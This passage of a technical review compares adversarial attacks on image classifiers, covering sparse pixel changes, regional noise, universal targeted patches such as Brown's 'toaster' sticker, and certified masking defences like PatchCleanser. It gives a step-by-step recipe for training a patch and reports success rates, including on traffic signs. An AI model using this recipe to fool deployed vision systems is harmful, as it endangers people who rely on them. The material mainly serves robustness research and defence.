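The method uses only the classifier's scores, yet it outperformed gradient-based attacks. The best of these in the comparison reached error rates of 87.0% and 81.2% with the same number of pixels. Choosing a set of pixels is a discrete problem, and gradient steps easily get stuck on a poor set. With a limit of 150 pixels, random search succeeded on every image that VGG-16 had classified correctly, and half of these attacks needed at most 25 queries.

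The straight-line approximation shows why position matters. An attacker who picks positions at random changes values whose entries in w are, on average, of average size, while one who chooses freely can change those with the largest entries. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest 0.1% would be about 4.5 times the average size, which would raise the equivalent whole-image change from 0.25 to about 1.1 per value. It would rise further if a few entries were much larger than the rest, as they would be if the classifier relied on a few small details.

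Scattered pixels also allow far more choices of position than a square does. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels from 50,176, but only 42,025 places to put a 20 by 20 square. Moving the square onto one sensitive pixel also moves its other 399 pixels, whether or not they land on sensitive ones. A connected patch therefore loses most of the benefit of choosing positions, although its pixels can form a pattern that isolated dots can't. Croce and colleagues' results don't show how much of the attack's success comes from position alone, because the search changes colours at the same time.

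Networks trained to withstand faint noise can still be vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. Croce and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. Changing 24 pixels, about 2% of the picture, raised the networks' error rates to 85.7% and 81.0%.

### Faint noise in part of the image

A localised perturbation can also be faint. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with a standard method that moves each value by about 1 on the 0–255 scale at every step. They multiplied each step by a mask that let only 17%, 28% or 45% of the pixels change, arranged as a square in the centre, a frame around the edge or a random scatter.

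The team tested whether a perturbation made on one network also fooled another. For each pair of networks, they took 2,000 images on which the whole-image attack had transferred and repeated the attack with each mask. Averaged over the six pairs, 61% of the perturbations still transferred when limited to 17% of the pixels, 68% with 28% and 78% with 45%. These figures somewhat overstate the loss from restricting the perturbation to a region, because the whole-image attack scores 100% by construction and the test excluded images on which only the regional attack would have transferred.

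The mask's location clearly affected how large the perturbation had to be. With the smallest masks, the centre square needed the smallest perturbation in the ℓ2 norm for all six pairs of networks, followed by the random scatter and then the frame. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm for two of the pairs, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Region | From AlexNet to ResNet-50 | From ResNet-50 to AlexNet |
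|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 6.39 | 6.79 |
| Centre square, 90 pixels wide | 5.33 | 3.54 |
| Random scatter, 17% of pixels | 7.41 | 4.59 |
| Frame, 20 pixels wide | 10.1 | 4.77 |

The shortest whole-image perturbation can never be longer than the shortest regional one, because every regional perturbation is also a permitted whole-image perturbation. In this experiment, the attack needed a shorter perturbation in the small centre square than across the whole image because it doesn't minimise length. It changes every available value by the same amount, however little that value matters, so much of the whole-image perturbation's length comes from changes to the background.

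In the straight-line approximation, restricting this attack to a share a of the image shortens the perturbation if the region holds more than a fraction √a of the classifier's total sensitivity. The small centre square covers 16% of the image, so it must hold more than 40% of the sensitivity, which is plausible for photographs with the main object in the middle. A random scatter should not shorten the perturbation, yet it did for two of the six pairs. This may be a selection effect, because the averages include only perturbations that still transferred and so leave out the images that were hardest to attack within a region.

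Confining the perturbation to a region raised the largest change to any single value, on average, for every mask and every pair of networks. With the smallest centre square, the average rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.06–0.15. However, 43% of the regional perturbations had a lower maximum than their whole-image counterparts.

*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* measured what is lost on the network under attack, an Inception-v3, when a mask confines the perturbation to the centre of the image. It describes the masks as leaving 75%, 50% and 25% of the pixels active, but its results imply smaller areas. The fast gradient sign method changes every value in the mask by the same amount, so the average change over the whole image should fall in proportion to the mask's area. That average fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, so the masks covered about 56%, 25% and 6% of the image.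 The paper's percentages appear to describe the side of the square mask, not its area.

We can also use these areas and the published averages to calculate how much stronger the noise became inside the mask. The table shows this increase relative to the whole-image version of each attack, alongside the factor of 1/a that the linear rule predicts.

| Area | Predicted strength | Gradient descent: strength | Gradient descent: success | Carlini and Wagner's attack: strength | Carlini and Wagner's attack: success |
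|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 82% |
| 56% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 100% | 1.5 | 88% |
| 25% | 4 | 2.3 | 84% | 2.3 | 82% |
| 6% | 16 | 4.7 | 36% | 6.3 | 72% |

The noise grew less than the rule predicts, probably because the centre of a photograph matters more than the average region. With the smallest mask, projected gradient descent also took about 24 times as many steps as on the whole image, and Carlini and Wagner's attack took about 7 times as many. The single-step method can't compensate by running longer, and its success rate fell from 76% to 22%, even though it only had to halve the classifier's confidence.

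These figures come from 50 images and one network. The strength of 4.7 is also hard to reconcile with the stated settings for gradient descent. A limit of 0.02 per value and steps of 0.01 should let the noise at most double, so the attack may have exceeded its limit. The general trend agrees with the results of Godfrey and colleagues, since success fell little until the region became quite small.

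### Masking the patch out

A defender can cover a patch and classify the rest of the image, but covering a whole-image perturbation would cover the image too. However, the defender doesn't know where the patch is, and a tool that looks for it may miss a new design. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained detectors that recognised known patches on everyday photographs with at least 99% accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee that they would recognise patches made to evade them.

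A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the result on a particular image, whatever the patch shows and wherever the attacker puts it. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence and the network's parameters. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, achieve this with any image classifier by masking the picture twice. They use a fixed set of square masks, usually 36 in a 6 by 6 grid, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any possible patch. The defence then works as follows:

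1. It classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each prediction that differs from the most common one, keeps the mask that produced it and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the two-mask predictions agree with the one-mask prediction, it returns that label.
3. If no such prediction passes, it returns the most common label from step 1.

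If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence is guaranteed to return the correct label for every patched version of that image.

This holds because one of the masks covers the patch. With that mask in place, the patched image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the prediction is correct. The predictions in step 1 therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong label can't pass step 2 either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct prediction. If the most common label is wrong, the correct one is among the predictions that differ from it. That prediction passes step 2 because its mask already covers the patch and the classifier is right under every second mask, so the defence never reaches step 3.

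For a patch p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

p + s − 1

pixels wide, or a patch could fall between two masks without fitting under either. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, six positions in each direction give s = 33 and masks 64 pixels wide. Each mask hides 8% of the picture to guard against a patch that covers 2%, and two masks can hide 16%. More masks with a smaller spacing would hide less, but they take longer to run. The defender also has to estimate the patch size in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real patch is larger.

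### How many images a defence can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a defence labels correctly with such a guarantee. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any permitted attack. Using a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues reached 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than one point below that of the undefended network. Certified accuracy was 66.4% for a 1% patch, 59.0% for a 3% patch and 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the image.

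*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared how well later defences handle a patch of the same size. One was *PatchCURE* (2023), a faster relative of PatchCleanser. Others use smoothing, which classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a vote, so a patch can affect only a limited number of votes.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues | 83.9% | 62.1% |
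| *PatchCURE* | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Three smoothing defences | 69.3–71.4% | 38.3–41.4% |
| MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues | 81.3% | 39.5% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 75.5%, with only one round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly six cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree, the defence returns the label that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the most common label. An attacker can still influence the predictions made while the patch is visible, and could try to give a wrong label six votes too. A seventh vote for the correct label would also defeat the rule, because the defence might then return the most common label, which could be wrong. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for a method with a weaker guarantee, detecting a patch without recovering the label. It is too early to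 treat 75.5% as the best result for recovering labels.

MRCert has a lower certified accuracy because it also gives guarantees for photographs that may already contain a patch, like those a system in use receives. The older masking defences certify only clean test images with known labels. If a patch fools the undefended classifier, the mask that removes it changes the label, so the predictions disagree and the check fails. Zhou and colleagues use up to four masks at once in MRCert, which lets it certify some patched images. When a 16-pixel patch made the undefended classifier mislabel ImageNet images, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of them. *PatchCURE* certified none, though it often recovered the right label.

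All the masking defences rely on the classifier recognising a partly masked object. According to *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), raising certified accuracy amounts to keeping the classifier accurate on images with two masks. This is harder for some kinds of picture than for others. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of images, depending on the network. A single mask over the centre can hide the digits on a speed-limit sign, making the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the smaller of the two networks, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

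Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs with pairs of masks over them, many of them near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell by at most 2.4 points. They did each training run only once and tested on 2,000 images, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

The guarantee also depends on the perturbation being in one piece. Against two patches, the defender must use every pair of masks as a single mask, and the classifier must be correct under any four masks. When Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch that covers 2%. Against 50 scattered pixels, the same method would have to check combinations of up to 100 masks. One of those combinations uses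 all 36 masks in the grid and hides the whole image, so the defence could not certify any image, even though the attacker changes only 0.1% of the pixels.

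## Achieving all three at once with a patch

An adversarial patch can be universal, targeted and localised at the same time. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with a printed sticker whose target was "toaster". When they photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, VGG-16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, the network labelled a new picture "toaster" with 99% confidence, even though they had not designed the sticker for that table or for bananas.

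### How to train a patch

The attacker chooses a target class t and then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a random training image.
2. Pick a random position, rotation and scale.
3. Rotate and scale the patch accordingly, and insert it at the chosen position in place of the pixels underneath.
4. Feed the result to the classifier and compute the logarithm of its confidence in t.
5. Use the gradient to change the pixels of the patch so that this number rises.

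After many repetitions, the patch works on most images, wherever it is placed and from different camera angles. To attack several networks with one patch, the attacker adds up the networks' log-confidences in step 4.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five convolutional ImageNet classifiers. They trained one patch on a single network, another on all five, and a third on four of the five to test it on the remaining one. They also tested their tie-dye disguise and, as a control, a photograph of a real toaster. For each patch size, they inserted the patch at random positions in 400 test images.

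According to Karmon and colleagues, patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time on the networks used in training. On a 224 by 224 image, this is a square about 71 pixels wide. A disguised patch needed about 35% of the image for a similar result. Croce and colleagues point out that the patch for the unseen network rarely succeeded when it covered only 5% of the image. The photograph of a real toaster was far less effective than the trained patches.

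The printed patch was also harder to use on unfamiliar software. It had some effect on Demitasse, a commercial image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may have weakened it.

They remark that a patch in this setting has to be much larger than one for an untargeted, white-box attack on a single image at a single position, such as the one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues. The two attacks differ in the target, the number of images, the freedom to choose a position and the knowledge of the network, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference accounts for the extra area.

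### Dropping one requirement at a time

Karmon and colleagues provide a better comparison because they kept the patch size fixed. They attacked Inception-v3 with square patches covering 2% of the image, optimised for up to 10,000 steps. They placed the patches near the corners, where a patch was least likely to cover the main object.

In some experiments, they let the values in the square go beyond the range that an image can store, which they compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. No one could print such a square, but it shows how the network would respond if pixel values had no limits.

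| Square works on | Pixel values | Chosen class | Chosen class, at least 90% confidence | Original class lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, one position | Unrestricted | 91% | 79% | 98% |
| New images | Unrestricted | 89% | 43% | 100% |
| New images | Valid only | 74.1% | 28.3% | 78.9% |

The squares in the top row failed when shifted by one pixel. They also failed on a different photograph, unless the team copied a wide border of the original photograph along with them, so they evidently depended on the pixels around them.

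To make a square that worked across more images and positions, the team drew a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at every step. They stopped once the network had assigned the target class at least 90% confidence for 30 steps in a row. They made squares this way for 14 target classes and tested them on 100 new images.

Making the square universal lowered its success rate only slightly, from 91% to 89%, when its pixel values were unrestricted. Under the stricter measure, the rate fell from 79% to 43%. A universal square could still make the target the most likely class, but often by a smaller margin. Restricting the universal square to valid pixel values lowered its success rate by about 15 percentage points on either measure. The image-specific and universal results are not perfectly comparable, because the image-specific tests used random target classes and the universal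 tests used a fixed set of 14.

In all three rows, the patches removed the original class 5 to 11 points more often than they produced the chosen one. For whole-image universal perturbations on the same network, Poursaeed and colleagues found that targeting lowered the success rate by 31 points. The patch figures probably understate the effect of targeting, however, because every patch was optimised for a target. A patch designed only to remove the original label might well have done so on more than 78.9% of images.

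The attack's success also depended on the square's position. The figures for new images come from squares in the bottom right corner. When the team moved the unrestricted universal squares across each test image in steps of two pixels, the network reported the target with at least 90% confidence at 83% of positions, compared with 43% in the corner. A plausible reason is that the corner is a poor position for the attack and that random placement during training seldom puts the square there.

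Karmon and colleagues used a patch one-fifth the size of the 10% patch that Brown and colleagues needed. This doesn't mean that their optimisation method was better, because their square patches did not have to survive rotation, scaling or printing, and they counted a 74.1% success rate as effective.

### Baseballs and volcanoes

The averages combine 14 targets whose results differed widely. With valid pixel values, the baseball patch gave "baseball" an average confidence of 98% on photographs of bananas, while the volcano patch gave "volcano" only 6%. On photographs of aircraft wings, where the volcano patch did unusually well, the figures were 99% for the baseball patch and 49% for the volcano patch.

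Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball is easy to imitate in a small square because its texture and stitching identify it, whereas people and networks recognise a volcano by its overall shape. "Tree frog", another class with a distinctive local texture, was also an easy target. They offer this explanation only as a guess, since they tested just 14 of the 1,000 classes.

The results also depended on what was in the photograph. Even the baseball patch gave its target an average confidence of only 18% on pictures of academic gowns, and nearly all the other patches scored zero there. Hatchets were almost as resistant. So if an attacker can choose the target but not the scene, a patch with a high average success rate may still fail completely on the object in front of the camera.

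### Patches made without gradients

Croce and colleagues added the requirements one by one and enlarged the patch each time. Their random search for scattered pixels needs only the classifier's scores, and they adapted it to repaint small squares inside the patch. For a single image, the search also tries moving the patch. A universal patch has to work at random positions, so the attack tests it on 30 training images at a time and replaces the images and positions every 10,000 steps.

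The table gives the results on VGG-16, along with those of attacks that do use gradients. The range in the bottom row covers two versions of the search.

| Works on | Goal | Patch | Share of image | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | Any wrong class | 20 × 20 | 0.8% | 87.8% | 98.3% |
| One image | Chosen class | 40 × 40 | 3.2% | 72.7% | 99.4% |
| New images | Chosen class | 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 70.8–72.9% | 99.6% |

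The search could query the classifier up to 10,000 times per image for an untargeted patch and 50,000 times for a targeted one. The median number of queries was 429 for untargeted attacks and 14,407 for targeted attacks, even though the targeted patch was four times as large. The paper lists a limit of 100,000 queries for the universal patch, but according to its appendix, these are steps that each query the classifier on 30 images, for a total of three million queries. The attacker makes these queries only once, so for more than 60 images, a universal patch takes fewer queries than image-specific patches that each use the full 50,000.

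For an attacker without access to gradients, having to force a chosen class lowered the success rate from 87.8% to 72.7%, despite a larger patch and a higher query limit. Making the patch universal as well lowered the rate by at most two more points, but with a patch 1.6 times as large. On ResNet-50, the rate fell from 79.5% to 55.6% with targeting, and then to about 30% with universality added.

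These drops come more from the search than from the limits of a patch that size. When the attacker had the model's gradients, a universal targeted patch covering 5% of the image succeeded 94.9% of the time on ResNet-50, and an image-specific one 94.8%, so making the patch universal barely affected its success. Smaller patches might still reveal a difference, because success rates this close to 100% can't show whether one attack is much stronger than the other.

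The choice of target again had a large effect. The "digital clock" patch succeeded 97.0% of the time on VGG-16 and 92.5% on ResNet-50. The patch for "colobus", a kind of monkey, succeeded 80.1% of the time on VGG-16 and never on ResNet-50. The gradient-based patches averaged 94.9% over ten classes on ResNet-50, so none of the ten can have failed completely. The search probably got stuck on "colobus" because none of its small changes raised the target's score enough to guide it.

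### Multiplying the costs

In the straight-line approximation, the ℓ2 distance to class t grows by a factor of 1/√a for a patch covering a share a of the image, and by 1/cos θ for a shared direction at an angle θ to the image's own. Together, these give

‖δ‖ = m_t / (√a · ‖w_t‖ · cos θ).

This is exact for a linear classifier if a is the region's share of the squared length of w_t and θ is measured inside the region. Multiplying penalties from separate experiments is much less certain to work, because the best shared direction may change with both the target and the region.

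Inception-v3 allows a rough test, because Carlini and Wagner's distances and the 2% patches of Karmon and colleagues both come from that network. The increase in perturbation length needed for universality, a factor of about 39, has to come from CaffeNet. Lengths are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Requirement added | Multiplier | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (one image, any wrong class, whole image) | | 0.32 |
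| A chosen class | 3 | 0.96 |
| Only 2% of the image | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| The same change for most images | 39 | 267 |

The square contains 42 × 42 × 3 = 5,292 values. If each changes by half the pixel range, the total change has a length of 0.5 × √5,292, or about 36. That is five times the estimated length needed for a targeted patch on one image, but only a seventh of that needed for a universal one. Even changing every value by the full range would only double the length.

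For single images, the estimate agrees with the experiments. White-box attacks with patches covering 2% to 3% of the image reached a chosen class in 91% to 99% of cases, with the 91% coming from an attack with unrestricted values. The corresponding rule for an ℓ∞ budget also fits the results well. On Inception-v3, reaching a random target class required an average change of 1.5 per value on the 0–255 scale, so an attack on 14% of the image should need about 11. In *IAP*, an attack of this kind on four other networks, with a limit of 16 per value, succeeded on 70.5% to 98.8% of images.

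Universal, targeted patches covering 2% of the image reached the target 74.1% of the time with valid pixel values, although simple multiplication predicts that such patches are impossible. Comparing areas also shows that multiplication fails badly for universal patches. The length available to a patch grows with √a, and the length it needs shrinks with √a, so an attack that needs three times the length at a given area should need three times the area. Croce and colleagues made the patch four times as large when they added a target, which roughly fits this rule. By the same rule, universality would require 39 times the area, more than the whole image, but they made the patch only 1.6 times as large, and the success rate did not fall when they used gradients.

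The discrepancy is partly due to the factor of 39, which is only a rough guide from a different network. But the factor would have to be about 5 to remove the discrepancy. The more basic problem is that gradients describe only small changes, which also limits the area rule. A patch can contain recognisable features of the target, such as fur or eyes, which need not line up with the gradients of each photograph.

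For faint perturbations over the whole image, multiplying the separate losses gives the opposite error. In the four-way comparison by Poursaeed and colleagues, it predicts a 75% success rate for a universal, targeted perturbation, but the actual rate is 52%. The sizes of the two errors can't be compared, because one is measured in success rates and the other in lengths. Still, achieving universality and a chosen class together is harder than multiplication predicts when the perturbation is faint, and much easier when it is a patch.

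### Unfamiliar networks

All these high success rates depend on access to the network's gradients or scores. Croce and colleagues trained universal targeted patches with two methods, and the patches worked on 93% to over 99% of new images on the networks they were made for. Patches trained on ResNet-50 succeeded on VGG-16 only 3.3% of the time with the better method, and patches trained on VGG-16 never succeeded on ResNet-50 with either method.

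Training on several networks at once helps somewhat. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made patches so that developers could test classifiers quickly. Each 50-by-50-pixel patch has its own target, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar". They optimised the patches on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, with random rotations of up to 22.5° and random shifts, and applied them to 5,000 images.

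| Network | Used in training? | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patched | Target predicted | Target among top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% | 73.9% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% | 50.4% |
| Inception-v3 | No | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% | 31.7% |
| GoogLeNet | No | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| MobileNet | No | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% | 8.3% |

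Even on the three training networks, the patches fell well short of the 95% to over 99% that Croce and colleagues achieved with same-size patches made for one network. Each patch had to fool three networks and still work when rotated, and it was trained on only 20 images.

On the twelve unseen networks that Pintor and colleagues examined in detail, the target success rate ranged from 0.3% to 10.6%. The target class often ranked high without being the top prediction. On GoogLeNet, it came first for 9.0% of images, but was in the top five for 32.6% and the top ten for 48.2%. The patch features that make a network predict "banana" thus carry over to unseen networks to some extent, but usually not strongly enough to make it the top prediction.

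The patches also lowered accuracy on unseen networks, by 28 percentage points on Inception-v3 and 20 on MobileNet. Some of this loss occurs because the patch hides part of the picture. In a wider test of 127 networks, accuracy with randomly generated patches closely followed clean accuracy. Accuracy with the optimised patches followed it less closely, so their content evidently mattered too.

### Vision transformers and newer systems

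The same ten patches barely affect vision transformers. When Kumar and Agarwal tried them on ten classifiers in 2026, the target success rate was 0.71% on ViT-B/16 and 0.67% on Swin-Tiny, both transformers, whose accuracy fell by only about two points. The success rate was 7.0% on ResNet-50 and 46.1% on ResNet-18, which was one of the networks used to make the patches.

When Kumar and Agarwal added random noise like that produced by cameras, the patches' success rate rose from 7.0% to as much as 30.3% on ResNet-50, and from 0.67% to as much as 10.8% on Swin-Tiny. The noise probably obscures the photographed object more than the patch's bold pattern. Tests on clean photographs may therefore underestimate how well a patch works in poor lighting or with a cheap camera.

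A transformer that resists patches made for other networks is still vulnerable to an attacker who has access to it. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes a defence for transformers and tests it against several attacks, using single patches 40 to 50 pixels wide. In one test with the method of Brown and colleagues, the defence raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on patched ImageNet pictures by 75 points to 77.9%, so the undefended network was right on only about 3% of them. Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show how often the patches produced the attacker's chosen class.

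*IAP* did measure target success, on Swin Transformer Base. Its version of Brown's method made the network classify 97.9% of images as "toaster", and its version of Karmon's did so for every image. These patches covered 14% of the picture, compared with 2% to 5% in most of the earlier tests. Together, the results suggest that transformers are about as easy to fool as convolutional networks when the attacker can use their gradients, at least with a large patch. They also suggest that patches made on small convolutional networks are a poor way to test transformers.

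Ai and colleagues studied patches for models that answer questions about images in words. They found that patches shared across images needed more queries and reached their target less reliably than patches made for individual images, because the model is sensitive to different regions in different images.

### What the attacker gives up

Attackers who want all three properties usually give up invisibility first, because a patch has so few pixels that each must change a great deal. Designers have tried to hide patches in QR codes and other familiar patterns, but *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) reports that the harder they tried to disguise a patch, the less effective it became. The survey also notes that visibility may matter little in practice, since people rarely check the images that automated systems receive.

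A targeted patch can be almost invisible if it doesn't have to be universal. *IAP* searches each photograph for a region that strongly affects the classifier but has enough texture to hide changes. It then adjusts the red, green and blue values of each pixel by similar amounts, so that the brightness changes more than the colour. In a test with 28 people who had a background in machine learning, participants picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a standard attack that changed each colour value by up to 16. The method takes about 19 seconds to compute a patch for each new photograph, so a single printed sticker can't be used for all of them.

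A near-invisible patch also needs enough space to work. On Swin Transformer Base, such patches produced the target class on 72.2% of images when they covered 2% of the picture, on at least 90.7% from 4% upwards, and on 99.4% at 14%. Larger patches were also harder to see, because the attack could spread smaller changes over more pixels. An ordinary patch becomes more conspicuous as it grows, so the attacker can't make it harder to see by enlarging it without giving up universality.

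The attacker gives up small size as well as invisibility. A square covering 2% of the image is enough to fool a known network when the attacker inserts it digitally and accepts some failures. Brown and colleagues needed about 10% for a patch that also worked at different angles and scales, and 35% for a disguised one. Printing adds further difficulties, and *REAP* (2023), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, found that success in simple digital tests did not predict success in practice.

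On an unseen network, the attacker also loses control over which wrong class the network predicts. This was clearest in three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks that Pintor and colleagues included among their unseen models. The patches lowered these networks' accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, but the networks predicted the intended class for at most 0.5% of images.

Attacks are much more likely to succeed when any wrong answer will do. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed on convolutional networks to stop a classifier from recognising a person also worked on transformers, with success rates from 40% to over 99%. The lowest rate was for a model pre-trained on a much larger set of images than the standard ImageNet collection. The attack succeeded 66% of the time against a version pre-trained on standard ImageNet.

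## When the properties help one another

Adding a requirement can never raise the best possible success rate on a given network and set of images, but it can change what kind of perturbation the optimiser finds. A perturbation that has to work on most photographs may also work after an attacker moves it or cuts out a piece of it. If it does, the next requirement reduces the success rate less than it would alone.

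### A signal concentrated in a few places

Park and colleagues looked for such side effects of universality. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad classes, such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus", each made up of six ImageNet classes. All the perturbations were targeted. To isolate the effect of universality, they used projected gradient descent and the same budget for both image-specific and universal perturbations.

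When amplified, the universal perturbations showed recognisable bird and cat heads, mushrooms and outlines of cars, while the image-specific ones looked like noise. To test whether the network responds to the parts a person recognises, the team cut out 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels and measured how often each produced the target class without the rest of the perturbation. Under the ℓ2 budget, some squares contained much larger changes than others, so the team first scaled them all up to the ℓ2 norm of the strongest. The target was easiest to recognise in the most successful squares.

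This means a localised perturbation can use weaker changes than it would need if the signal were spread evenly. Such a square covers 13% of a 224 by 224 image. With an even spread, it would have 13% of the whole perturbation's effect on the scores in the straight-line approximation, so its changes would have to be nearly eight times as strong to make up for the missing area. If the best square held 40% of the signal, for example, changes 2.5 times as strong would be enough.

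The weaker squares also contributed to the attack's success. Under the ℓ∞ budget, success fell when the team blanked them out or replaced them with copies of the strongest squares. The contrast with image-specific perturbations is less certain, because the team judged by eye that these have no meaningful regions and did not test pieces of them. The experiment therefore shows that universal perturbations are concentrated, but not how much of this is due to their universality.

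### Tolerance to shifts

For the second test, the team computed image-specific "bird" perturbations for 256 photographs and shifted each one across its own photograph in steps of four pixels, wrapping it around at the edges. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the success rate fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes. Universal perturbations of the same size still succeeded more often than chance after shifts of various lengths, although their tolerance to shifting was only approximate.

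If a network recognises objects wherever they are, a universal perturbation should still work when shifted. Let T be a shift and δ a targeted universal perturbation. A shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph, so the network should assign T(x) + δ to the target class. Shifting the whole picture back gives x + T⁻¹(δ), which should get the same label, so the shifted perturbation T⁻¹(δ) should work on the original photograph x. The argument fails for an image-specific perturbation, which need not work on T(x).

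Karmon and colleagues saw the same contrast in patches, but they had trained their universal patches at random positions. Park and colleagues used a fixed set of images without shifting them, so the tolerance came with universality, without any extra step to produce it.

Shift tolerance also casts doubt on how varied universal perturbations are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered theirs diverse because any two were nearly perpendicular. But moving a finely detailed pattern by a few pixels can make it almost perpendicular to the original, even though it shows the same thing. Park and colleagues found that repeated runs towards the same target produced patterns that looked alike, and they suspect that these contain much the same signal.

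### What a network can learn from a perturbation

Since universal perturbations look more like their target, one might expect them to contain more of what networks use to recognise it. Park and colleagues tested this with a method devised by Ilyas and colleagues:

1. Take a training photograph and pick one of the ten classes at random.
2. Add a perturbation that targets this class.
3. Label the photograph with the target class, so that a dog with a faint "bird" perturbation counts as a bird.
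4. Train a new network on many such photographs and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

The random labels are unrelated to what the photographs show, so the new network can learn only from the perturbations. If it then recognises real birds, the perturbations must contain features that real birds also have.

Networks trained on image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for those trained on universal ones. The gap was similar under an ℓ∞ budget (78.7% and 26.5%) and on CIFAR-10 (64.3% and 23.3%). Universal perturbations thus contain some useful signal, but much less than image-specific ones. The team left out images on which a universal perturbation failed and reduced the other training set to match, so failed attacks do not explain the gap.

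To see where the signal disappears, they varied the number of images K from which they computed each perturbation.

| Size of base set (K) | Accuracy of the new network | Lead over guessing (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (image-specific) | 74.5% | 64.5 points |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 points |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 points |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 points |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 points |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 points |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 points |

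The accuracy for K = 256 is below the main result of 23.2% because the team used one fixed training setting for this series but reported the best of several for the main result. Most of the signal had gone by K = 32, but the perturbations only began to look clearly like birds at about K = 64, so resemblance to the target does not simply replace the signal.

Sharing the budget between two images can't explain the early drop. The team trained networks on image-specific perturbations of half the usual length, since each image would get about half the budget if two shared it. These networks reached 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for K = 2. A perturbation for two images seems to be different in kind, perhaps because it has to interact with different features in each.

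Limiting the variety of the images hardly helped. Perturbations that only had to work on images from one broad class gave 23.9%, and those that only had to work on images from a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, gave 27.1%.

Networks that rely on the same features should be vulnerable to the same perturbations. Park and colleagues therefore tested their perturbations on a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, and on a VGG-16. They counted only images on which the attack had fooled the first network, so that the higher success rate of image-specific attacks there would not bias the comparison. For each of the ten target classes, universal perturbations made the new networks predict the target less often than image-specific ones did.

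### Universality within one photograph

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*. They compared a basic gradient attack with a stronger one that adds random resizing, smoothing and momentum. With each attack, they computed a targeted perturbation for each image on DenseNet-121, then added it to all the other images and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. The stronger attack, already known to transfer better, also produced more universal perturbations.

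This is weak evidence that universality improves transfer, because it compares only two attacks, and the additions could improve both properties independently. Wei and colleagues' own method tests this more directly. At each step, it cuts out a random tenth of the photograph, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation to the enlarged piece and to the whole photograph. It then changes the perturbation to push both towards the target class and to make the network's internal responses to them more alike. They call the result self-universality, since the perturbation has to work on many parts of one image instead of many images.

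The table shows how often the perturbations produced the target class on a network they were not made for, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16. The logit loss simply raises the target's score.

| Made on | Tested on | Cross-entropy loss | With self-universality | Logit loss | With self-universality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 54.2% | 71.8% | 75.5% |
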